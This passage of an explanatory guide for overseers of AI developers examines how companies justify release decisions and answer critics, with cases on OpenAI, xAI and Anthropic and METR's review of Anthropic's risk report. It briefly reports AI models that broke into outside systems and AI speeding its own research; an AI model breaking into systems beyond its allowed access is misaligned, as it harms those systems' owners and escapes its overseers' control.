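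Both views can be right about the same statement, since calling it a neutralization means only that it suspends a rule. But a wide purpose creates an obligation that a narrow one doesn't. A gang member acting for the gang can ignore a victim outside it, while a developer acting for humanity has to consider the people its model harms, because they are part of humanity.

Sometimes the larger purpose people cite is their actual motive. Mackenzie and Yates (2015), in *Collectors on illicit collecting*, studied what collectors of rare orchids and antiquities said in public about markets they knew to be partly illegal. The collectors spoke of preservation, beauty and culture. Mackenzie and Yates conclude that these ideals mainly explain why people collect, whereas the other techniques deflect blame. Yet collectors who believe they are saving orchids also create the demand that leads to poaching.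 Likewise, a developer's stated purpose can be the real reason for a decision, rather than a rationalization, even if nobody has weighed the harm.

### Benefit to humanity

According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said in an interview published by Politico on October 4, 2026 that society should accept some bad outcomes in exchange for AI's benefits and wide public access. Slashdot's headline uses the phrase "some bad things happening", while Stanciuc (2026) is titled *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Because these wordings differ, an overseer should code the statement from Politico's own text.

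Altman's position is more candid than a denial of injury, and the case for it is strong. Doctors prescribe drugs with dangerous side effects, and a society that tolerated no harm would have no medicine. AI has already helped biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The possible gains are far larger. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so a release that brought a complete cure forward by one month would save about 800,000 lives.

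The weak point is the link between the release and the cure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told investors AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called this timeline impossible. Drug company executives and medical experts object that AI can't bypass clinical trials and approvals, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

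Even if a drug needs ten years of trials, discovering it a month late still delivers it a month late. The effect of a model's release date on cures depends on whether researchers are waiting for that model. Releasing a general chatbot a month sooner might bring a cure forward by a month, an hour or not at all. AlphaFold's success is little evidence either way, because AlphaFold is a specialized tool.

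Enormous stakes are also a reason for caution. If an accident with a half-tested model led governments to block medical AI for a year, patients would lose about twelve times as much as they would from a month's delay.

Altman's remark is not yet a neutralization, because he doesn't use it to exempt a particular release from a promise. It would become one if OpenAI used it to defend skipping a promised safeguard.

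### National security and China

In March 2025, Google responded to the US government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Part of this argument, that China will act anyway, is a defence of necessity. The further claim that the nation's safety matters more than the rule is an appeal to a higher loyalty.

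The strongest version of the argument is that advanced models can find weaknesses in other countries' networks, so a government without such models is exposed. Rules that slow only American companies could leave the United States exposed in this way. Officials seem to have believed this in private as well as in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, every one of which "came back to China". This is evidence that the officials were sincere, but it doesn't show that companies are, because companies have commercial interests that officials don't.

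The same work includes the opposite argument, that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as fiction and largely remains so. On this view, the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States, and many who promote the story profit from it. This argument weakens the claim of urgency more than the claim of danger, since Chinese models could be useful to an army even if nobody in Beijing thinks there is a race.

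*Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that talk of national survival turns policy questions with several reasonable answers into all-or-nothing choices. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often framed AI as a contest between hostile countries. It links this framing to requests for light regulation, such as an IBM executive's call for rules on specific uses rather than on "the technology itself".

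An overseer should check whether the purpose fits how the model is released. National security may justify giving a model to defence agencies or to the people who protect power grids. It is a much weaker reason for a public release, because foreign governments can then use the model too.

A company can also work with the military and still keep its own rules. In *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, Dobrygowski (2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic kept the safeguards despite the consequences, which counts in favour of its sincerity, although Dobrygowski suspects that technology leaders' moral stands are partly marketing.

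### Safety research at the frontier

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that a major reason it existed was that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It argued that some dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The company therefore could not do the research it thought most important without building such models.

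In the same text, Anthropic also accepted a norm, saying it must "make every effort" to avoid a situation in which safety research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. An overseer can therefore quote the developer for both the purpose and the rule that the purpose might override.

There is evidence for the rationale. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before selling it. In 2026, its researchers could rerun the models that had broken into outside systems and test why they did it, which people without access to those models could not have done. A critic could answer that there would have been no break-ins to study without frontier models.

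Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, have criticized the rationale at length. One argues that Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI before they started the company. At OpenAI, they led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and published research showing how reliably models improve with more data and computing power. They believed others would soon have done the same. The writer replies that Google's managers did not invest heavily until ChatGPT appeared, and guesses that OpenAI caused such a product to appear at least a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. The writer also thinks customers and regulators would have pushed any company to do much of the same safety training.

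The other writer argues that Anthropic dropped the restraint that had made its rationale believable. After talking with Amodei, two early investors reportedly believed that the company would not push the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said pushed the frontier. The writer also complains that Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if AI proved very hard to make safe, but never specified what evidence would lead it to do so.

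Some Anthropic employees replied that staying behind the frontier was never an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time. If so, an overseer can't treat it as an accepted norm, because an investor's impression of a conversation doesn't amount to a dated promise. Anthropic had also admitted the trade-off in 2023, when it warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the best ones. The first critic calls the post a one-sided counterargument and accepts that Anthropic's staff have made cogent arguments for their work. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace came close to an alarm, though Anthropic had set no threshold for it in advance.

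The estimate of "a few years" is a guess that nobody can check. A more damaging objection is that the founding rationale supports training frontier models but not, by itself, selling them, since Anthropic showed in 2022 that a company can study a model without selling it. Justifying sales requires the further premise that they pay for the research, and that premise would justify almost any profitable product.

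### When a purpose fits every release

OpenAI has used the same premise. Users criticized the company for launching Sora 2, a video generator, after Altman talked about the vast investment needed for AI that could help treat cancer. According to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, Altman answered that OpenAI needed capital mostly to build AI that can do science, and that products help attract that capital. This could be true, since such research is expensive. But the reason would apply equally well to a video app, a game or an advertising tool, so it doesn't help an overseer judge any one of them.

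A purpose is too general to test when it would support whatever the company decided. "We did it for patients" can explain a launch, and it can explain a delay just as easily. Suppose an overseer questions the imagined developer about its claim that hospitals need its half-tested model now. Here are vague and testable answers it might give, all invented:

| Question | Too general | Possible to check |
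|---|---|---|
| Does the purpose require this release, now, in this form? | "AI will transform medicine." | "Thirty hospitals are ready to start on Monday, and our older model can't do this job." |
| What would be lost by waiting a month? | "Every day counts." | An estimate of patients helped each month, made before the decision |
| Who gains, and who bears the risk? | "Everyone benefits." | A list that includes our investors and people who never use the model |
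| What result would show that the purpose was not served? | "History will judge us." | "If fewer than 20 hospitals use it after three months, we were wrong." |

The question about gains and risks matters most when a company claims to act for everyone. Dobrygowski cites a Pew survey in which 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades, while 35% expected a negative one. A developer can't assume people have agreed to the risk, even though they can be wrong about what will help them.

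Companies also gain goodwill from medical promises. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the industry's turn to health care as an attempt to repair its image. The benefits may still be real, but the overseer should check what share of a model's use is medical.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose hospitals would use the imagined developer's model to catch prescription errors, which would prevent 40 serious injuries a month. The outside tests need one more month. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, which would cause 400 serious injuries if left in place. If the flaw exists, the tests have an 80% chance of catching it, and the developer would then fix it.

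Injuries avoided by waiting: 0.10 × 0.80 × 400 = 32

Injuries caused by waiting: 40

On these figures, the developer is right to release the model now, but waiting would be better if the chance of a flaw were above 40 / (0.80 × 400) = 12.5%. Few people could reliably tell a 10% chance from a 13% one, so an honest developer could decide either way. The overseer should therefore look at who made the estimate and when.

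The harm from waiting also depends on what hospitals do in the meantime. If they could use the month for most of their own safety checks, the delay might push back their start by only a quarter of a month. Waiting would then lead to 10 injuries and prevent 32.

Now suppose that only 5% of the injuries from a flaw would happen in hospitals, because most would come from misuse by the general public. The developer could give hospitals the model at once and make everyone else wait for the tests:

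| Choice | Expected injuries that another choice could avoid |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 32 |
| Everyone waits a month | 40, or 10 if hospitals use the month for checks |
| Hospitals now, everyone else in a month | 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 |

The hospitals' need is a good reason for the last choice but a poor one for a general release. Other customers would also lose something by waiting, which the table leaves out. If their loss was the deciding factor, the developer should have given it as the reason.

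### Good deeds as credit

A developer may also use the metaphor of the ledger, citing its good deeds to excuse a breach. Schoultz and Flyghed group this with a broader habit of claiming to do less harm than another company would. All three companies they studied made this claim by pointing to their origins in a democratic country, particularly a Scandinavian one. An AI company can use its reputation for safety in the same way.

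The best argument for the ledger is that a good record is evidence. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes moral credentials from moral credits. Credentials change how people interpret an unclear act, whereas credits are something a person builds up and then uses to offset an act that everyone agrees is wrong. The paper compares credits to carbon offsets, which don't make a flight any cleaner.

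An overseer can fairly use a developer's record to interpret ambiguous conduct, but not to offset harm. If it is unclear whether a company misread its own rule or ignored it, the overseer can start with higher odds of an honest mistake if the company has kept ten earlier promises. But suppose the developer's safety research prevents 100 injuries a year. It prevents them whether or not the developer finishes the outside tests, so skipping the tests still adds 32 expected injuries in the example above. The research would count as a benefit of the early release only if the release had made it possible.

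A company's past restraint is evidence about how it behaves under pressure, but it does not excuse a later breach. This applies to Anthropic's decision to hold back a model in 2022 and to OpenAI's decision to pause some work on its Astra model in 2026.

### Do good deeds lead to bad ones?

Psychologists have studied whether people behave worse after doing something good, an effect they call moral licensing. If it happens in companies, a safety record that a company is proud of could be a warning sign. The evidence for the effect is weaker than one might expect from the hundreds of papers on it.

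*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is considered small and 0.5 medium. The moral licensing effect averaged 0.26 in published results but only 0.02 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive findings.

After a correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when other people could see what participants did and about zero (−0.01) when nobody could. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation, and that people who have shown others they are good feel free to relax a little. But the 0.51 is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.79.

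A well-known early experiment has also failed to replicate. In 2001, Monin and Miller asked participants to choose among five job applicants. When the best applicant was a woman or a Black man, participants were later more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people better. Xiao and colleagues repeated the study online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and reversed for gender (−0.38 to −0.50). Rotella and colleagues would expect little licensing online, where participants feel unobserved, but that doesn't explain the reversal.

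Extending the idea of licensing from individuals to companies is a further step. Nealon, writing for the University of California, describes a 2013 study in which Ormiston and Wong found that firms with a record of social responsibility were more likely to act irresponsibly later, especially if their chief executives cultivated a moral image. The pattern fits licensing but might have other causes. For example, large firms may do more of everything that attracts attention. In an AI company, the people who do the safety research are often not the ones who approve a release. Rotella and colleagues left out experiments in which one person's good deed licensed another's bad one, so their results do not cover this situation.

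An overseer shouldn't treat a developer's good works as a sign that it is about to break a rule. The greater concern may be that those works make the overseer more lenient. According to *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, people condemn a hit-and-run driver less if they know that the driver has helped the homeless, and employees tolerate more abuse from a boss who has behaved well before. Research on observers is still scarce, but guarding against this effect takes little effort. One person can judge whether the developer broke its rule, and how much harm that risked, before reading anything about its safety research or past restraint.

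## Judging replies that attack the critics

A developer that replies to an accusation by condemning its critics may leave the accusation unanswered. But critics are sometimes dishonest or break the law, so an overseer can't dismiss every reply that condemns them.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a nonprofit complains that the imagined developer released its model with half of the outside tests unfinished. The developer could respond in any of these invented ways:

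| Kind of reply | Example | Can it condemn the critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the objection | "The remaining tests cover languages the model doesn't support." | No |
| Disputing the facts | "The testers had finished 11 of the 12 tests." | No |
| Questioning motives | "This group needs a scandal to raise money." | Yes |
| Taking legal action | A lawsuit, or a legal demand for the group's emails | Yes |

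A reply that disputes a fact may embarrass the nonprofit, but it is still about the tests. Schoultz and Flyghed illustrate condemnation of the condemner with a company's claim that NGOs paint a negative picture "in order to obtain more funding". They code lawsuits against accusers separately, as a "legal response". An overseer should also treat lawsuits separately, because a company can have a good reason to sue, for example if a critic published its customers' data.

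### When a critic's interest matters

A critic's personal stake matters when the claim rests on the critic's word. Suppose a former employee says that managers ordered staff to stop testing early. Someone with nothing to gain might say this 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 16. Someone who now works for a rival might say it 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, a ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, the first person's account raises the probability that the claim is true to 94%, and the second's, though weaker evidence, still raises it to 67%.

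Lundin Petroleum, one of the companies Schoultz and Flyghed studied, indirectly accused local victims in Sudan of taking money to tell human rights organisations the stories those organisations wanted. If true, this would be a reason to doubt claims based on the victims' testimony, but not claims based on aerial photographs.

A critic's stake in the dispute hardly matters when anyone can check the evidence. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, which is the same no matter who funds the group. A critic with a stake may still leave out evidence that favours the company, and the remedy is to ask for that evidence.

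Motive is also relevant when it is itself in dispute, as in a lawsuit over an allegedly sham takeover bid, and when somebody asks for power, since the public has to predict how that person will use it.

### The deletion test

An overseer can tell whether a reply contains an answer by removing every sentence about the critic and reading what is left. For example, the imagined developer might write, "This group has predicted disaster for ten years. The remaining tests cover languages the model doesn't support." The second sentence remains, and the overseer can check it. If the developer had written only the first, the reply would contain no answer.

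Some sentences about a critic also answer the critic's claim. If a customer says that the developer hid the unfinished tests, "we told you about them in April" answers that customer, but it doesn't answer a regulator who asks why the tests were unfinished. So before deleting a sentence, the overseer should ask whether it addresses the claim this critic made, and whether it would still answer that claim if someone else made it.

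The test also has to cover everything the company said about the claim, because a single quotation can mislead. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI accusing OpenAI of misusing its trade secrets. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and "yet another front in Mr. Musk's ongoing campaign of harassment", according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Deleting the attack on Musk leaves little more than the word "baseless". But OpenAI had just won in court, so the overseer should look for its answer in the court papers.

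### xAI's automatic reply

In early January 2026, journalists asked xAI about reports that Grok was making sexualized images of children. The media team's address automatically replied "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. The safety team's automatic reply referred them to a child safety team, which did not immediately respond.

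"Legacy Media Lies" identifies no false claim, although it resembles a dispute about facts, and it fails the deletion test completely. It counts as the company's own statement, unlike Grok's "apology", because somebody at xAI presumably chose the words. But the message goes automatically to every journalist, whatever they ask, so it is poor evidence of what xAI thought about these images. A coder should count it once, however many newspapers quote it.

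The journalists' interests were irrelevant because Grok had posted the images publicly. Conger and colleagues reported separate estimates of the number of sexualized images of women, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Musk's quarrel with the Center therefore couldn't refute the claim.

By January 5, the British media regulator, Ofcom, had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, and a European Commission spokesperson had called the content illegal (Futurism, 2026). On January 14, xAI gave a substantive answer, announcing that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Deleting attacks on critics would leave that announcement intact. The overseer should code the two replies separately, because the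 later one doesn't turn the earlier one into an answer.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, several small nonprofits objected to OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. The Midas Project organized an open letter asking for transparency about the plan, and the letter gained more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI then served 15-page subpoenas on the group and its founder, Tyler Johnston. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested in the subpoenas that the group was acting for Elon Musk, who was suing the company.

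Encode, which had also criticized the restructuring, was working on SB 53, the California AI safety bill. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Encode's Nathan Calvin at home during dinner. Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill and used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". He also says Musk isn't involved with Encode. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces his account.

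OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he added that delivery by a sheriff is standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards. Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funds them, The Decoder reports.

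OpenAI had a plausible legal reason for asking about Musk. It was accusing him in court of running a campaign against the company, and secret payments to its critics would have been evidence of that. Calvin denied it, but he has a stake in the matter, so it was fair to want documents as well. American lawyers also commonly ask for more than they expect to get.

But the scope of the request counts against OpenAI. OpenAI could have tested its theory with records of payments from Musk and messages exchanged with him. A nonprofit's other correspondence about a state bill has little to do with that theory. Kwon's reason for choosing Encode also doesn't explain why OpenAI chose The Midas Project, so the overseer should ask for a separate reason for that choice.

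Without the remarks about funding, there is still Kwon's statement on SB 53, which answers a charge about OpenAI's lobbying, but there is nothing about the restructuring. Proof that Musk had paid for the open letter would have embarrassed the group, but the signatories' questions would have been just as valid. Responding to subpoenas takes a small nonprofit time and legal fees whether or not they uncover anything, so an overseer should want a stronger justification for them than for a rude press statement.

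### OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission for profit. In April 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to his lawsuit and counterclaims against him. It wrote that Musk "could not tolerate" the success of a company he had abandoned, and was building a rival "not for humanity but for Elon Musk" (OpenAI, 2025).

The filing opens with a nine-paragraph summary, and only the eighth paragraph gives a substantive answer to the charge. In that paragraph, OpenAI says that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-resourced in history. OpenAI later explains that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that the nonprofit would own shares in it. Anyone could check these statements against what OpenAI did next.

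Much of the rest of OpenAI's reply is about Musk, and some of it is relevant. He said that OpenAI's leaders had deceived him. OpenAI replied that he had favoured a for-profit structure in 2017, knew in advance about the one it created in 2019, and did not object. Those facts bear directly on whether anyone deceived him, but they would not answer a member of the public who thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

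OpenAI also pointed out that in March 2023 Musk backed a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4, days after quietly incorporating xAI. The timing is a good reason to doubt his account of why he backed it, but it doesn't affect whether a moratorium was a good idea. OpenAI didn't discuss in that passage whether the risks were real.

Musk's motive was the central question in the counterclaims themselves. OpenAI alleged that his group's $97.375 billion offer for its assets in February 2025 was a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. It cited the lack of any evidence of financing and a price it said was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel. It also said one backer had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the total. These details are relevant because they bear on Musk's intent, which OpenAI had to prove.

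In August 2025, a judge found OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk "sufficient" to proceed, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. The ruling meant that OpenAI had described a possible legal wrong but had not yet proved it. *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) adds that Musk's statements to the media about his bid for OpenAI were too far removed from courtroom advocacy to have the legal protection that covers litigation.

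Musk's own case reached a jury in 2026. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jurors, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). Removing the attack on Musk's motive leaves the argument that he was too late, and that argument won. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the claims on May 18. It found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, according to *The jury leaves us hanging* (Local News Matters), and so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Neither an overseer nor OpenAI can cite the verdict as an answer to that question.

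### When the critic is a developer

People outside AI companies also reply this way. In September 2026, the warning came from the developers' side when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and new regulation. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejected the call. According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

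"Panic" describes the worried people rather than the danger. Without that word, Sacks still takes two positions on the merits, that fears of harm are overblown and that developers are responsible for the safety of their own products. The overseer can ask for evidence that the fears are overblown. Sacks's question about permission is also a fair objection, as Anthropic's training delay two months later confirmed, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about competitors. The word "bluff" is from Bolt's headline, so a coder shouldn't attribute it to Sacks.

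Developers who ask for regulation often face a charge of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's November proposal to write into law a "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. It is almost impossible to establish whether Amodei secretly wants to hold back smaller rivals, but much easier to estimate the law's effect on them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Whatever the larger company's chief executive intends, the law protects that company if it covers both, but this objection fails if the smaller one is exempt.

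### How overseers can misuse the label

Calling a company's argument a neutralization also comments on the company, because most readers will take the word to mean "excuse" however it is defined. An overseer who writes "this is a classic denial of injury" and moves on to the next claim has avoided the argument as completely as a company that automatically responds to criticism by saying journalists are lying.

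When outsiders can run a developer's safety test themselves, they should do that instead of discussing its motives, or they risk the genetic fallacy.

Some working rules reduce the danger:

- Write down the company's argument, in words it would accept, and say what would make it correct, before choosing a label.
- Record whether the claim is true separately from which technique it resembles.
- Run the deletion test on the draft finding. Remove the labels and every remark about motive, and check that a reader could still tell what the company did wrong.
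- Disclose the overseer's own interests. A regulator may want a larger budget, and a watchdog group may need donations.
- Code critics' statements with the same codebook.

An essay by Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is a useful example for that last exercise. Karpf first agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI's risks worse. He then notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had two profitable quarters in a row. A coder should mark this as questioning motives. But the essay passes the deletion test, because removing those remarks leaves Karpf's agreement and an argument that regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Anthropic's commercial position is also relevant, since Karpf is asking who should be trusted to set the pace.

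Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The summary line above the article says that President Trump is "a fool to say no regulation's needed". This is a borderline case because the line insults a person but also takes a position on regulation, and an editor may have written it.

Coding statements from both sides also gives the overseer a baseline. If coders find attacks on motive in 12 of 40 company statements and 15 of 40 statements by critics, such attacks are a normal part of this dispute, and the overseer shouldn't hold them against the company alone.

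## Getting the records that show how a decision was made

A developer's public statements can show that a reason was available, but not that the developer acted on it. To find that out, an overseer needs what people at the company wrote before the decision was final. Five kinds of record help, although a company that expects an inspection can stage all of them.

| Record | Question it can answer | How a company could stage it | Check |
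|---|---|---|---|
| Dated decision memo | Did the decision-makers weigh this reason? | Write it once the launch date is fixed | Compare the file's history with contracts and launch bookings |
| Evaluation plan from before the results | What would have stopped the release? | Run the tests privately, then write a plan the model will pass | Count test runs in the computing logs |
| Dissents | Did anyone argue against the release, and did anything change? | Appoint a mild critic | Interview the critic alone |
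| Rejected alternatives | Would a lesser step have worked? | List options nobody would choose | Ask who costed each option, and when |
| Drafts of the risk report | How did the wording change on the way to publication? | Do the real editing in conversation | Compare the executives' version with the public one |

A developer can make its evaluation plan harder to fake by sending an outsider a hash of the plan before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a word. The plan stays secret, but the developer can later prove that it existed before testing. Since a developer could send hashes of ten plans and reveal only the plan its model passed, the outsider should also count the hashes.

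Drafts are useful because they show whether edits tended to make risks sound milder or more serious. Suppose the imagined developer's staff made 40 edits that changed how serious a risk sounded, and 31 of them made it sound milder. If each edit were independent and equally likely to go either way, 31 or more would be milder only about once in 3,000 times. That wouldn't prove bad faith, because risk specialists may write overcautious first drafts. The overseer should read the edits and ask what evidence prompted each one.

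### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and review data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

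METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An overseer should note when a developer drops a check like this and ask why, without assuming the answer is damning.

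Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

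Readers can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

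Anthropic's reason is serious, since a public recipe for faster AI research would worsen the race that the company says it fears. Withholding the details also suits Anthropic commercially, as its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged when he called them commercially sensitive. But the reason applies only to publication. Giving records to a regulator or reviewer who keeps them confidential wouldn't speed up anyone else's research, so a company needs another argument for withholding them from these people.

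### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

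METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

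Under Anthropic's policy, expecting automated research to double the pace of AI progress is enough to meet that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

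### Error, optimism or rationalization?

Anthropic has a good defence of the August sentence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was comparing the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR's headline figure compares the present with the past, so it also includes the effects of other causes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8) from AI alone. On that measure, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been true in October.

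Honest error is also plausible because people with no stake in the report made larger mistakes in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outside forecasters had not seen Anthropic's internal figures.

The uncertainty makes any firm statement about a factor of two risky. If 1.9 is the middle estimate and 2.8 the upper end of the 95% interval, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two:

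(ln 2 − ln 1.9) / ((ln 2.8 − ln 1.9) / 1.96) ≈ 0.26 standard deviations above the middle

A company that writes "not yet" in those circumstances may well be right, but it leaves out the information readers need most.

The omission fits optimism better than error, because Anthropic's staff had written the caveat down and the public version left it out. Anthropic also had a motive, since crossing the threshold brings extra obligations. But the caveat shows that someone at Anthropic had considered the unwelcome possibility, which a company that was only rationalizing might never have done. Anthropic then gave the document to an evaluator who could criticize it. It also published other bad news in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in a misuse filter that Anthropic had failed to notice, and that led it to revise an earlier risk rating.

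An overseer could call the August sentence a rationalization only if they knew that Anthropic would have written it whatever the estimate was. METR's work can't settle that, because it studied the speed of research and not how the sentence was drafted, but two sets of records could.

Two sets of records would help show how the decision was made. The first is the drafts, with the names of whoever removed the caveat and any reason they gave. The second is Anthropic's internal forecasts from July and August. If Anthropic's forecasters expected a doubling in August, the threshold was met then, and the November announcement came three months late. If they first expected it in October, the announcement was prompt. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but they are among the redacted evidence.

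The overseer should also ask for the drafting history of the policy's July 8 revision. There, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Its explanation is sensible, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. But Anthropic made the change about five weeks before it published a report that depended on the change.

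### What Anthropic's reviewers can demand

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy and has 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

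The November announcement may have triggered the rule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Since Anthropic says it met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model qualifies. An overseer should get Anthropic's interpretation in writing before the report comes out.

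The Trust can order a review regardless of the model's capability. It had not ordered one for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

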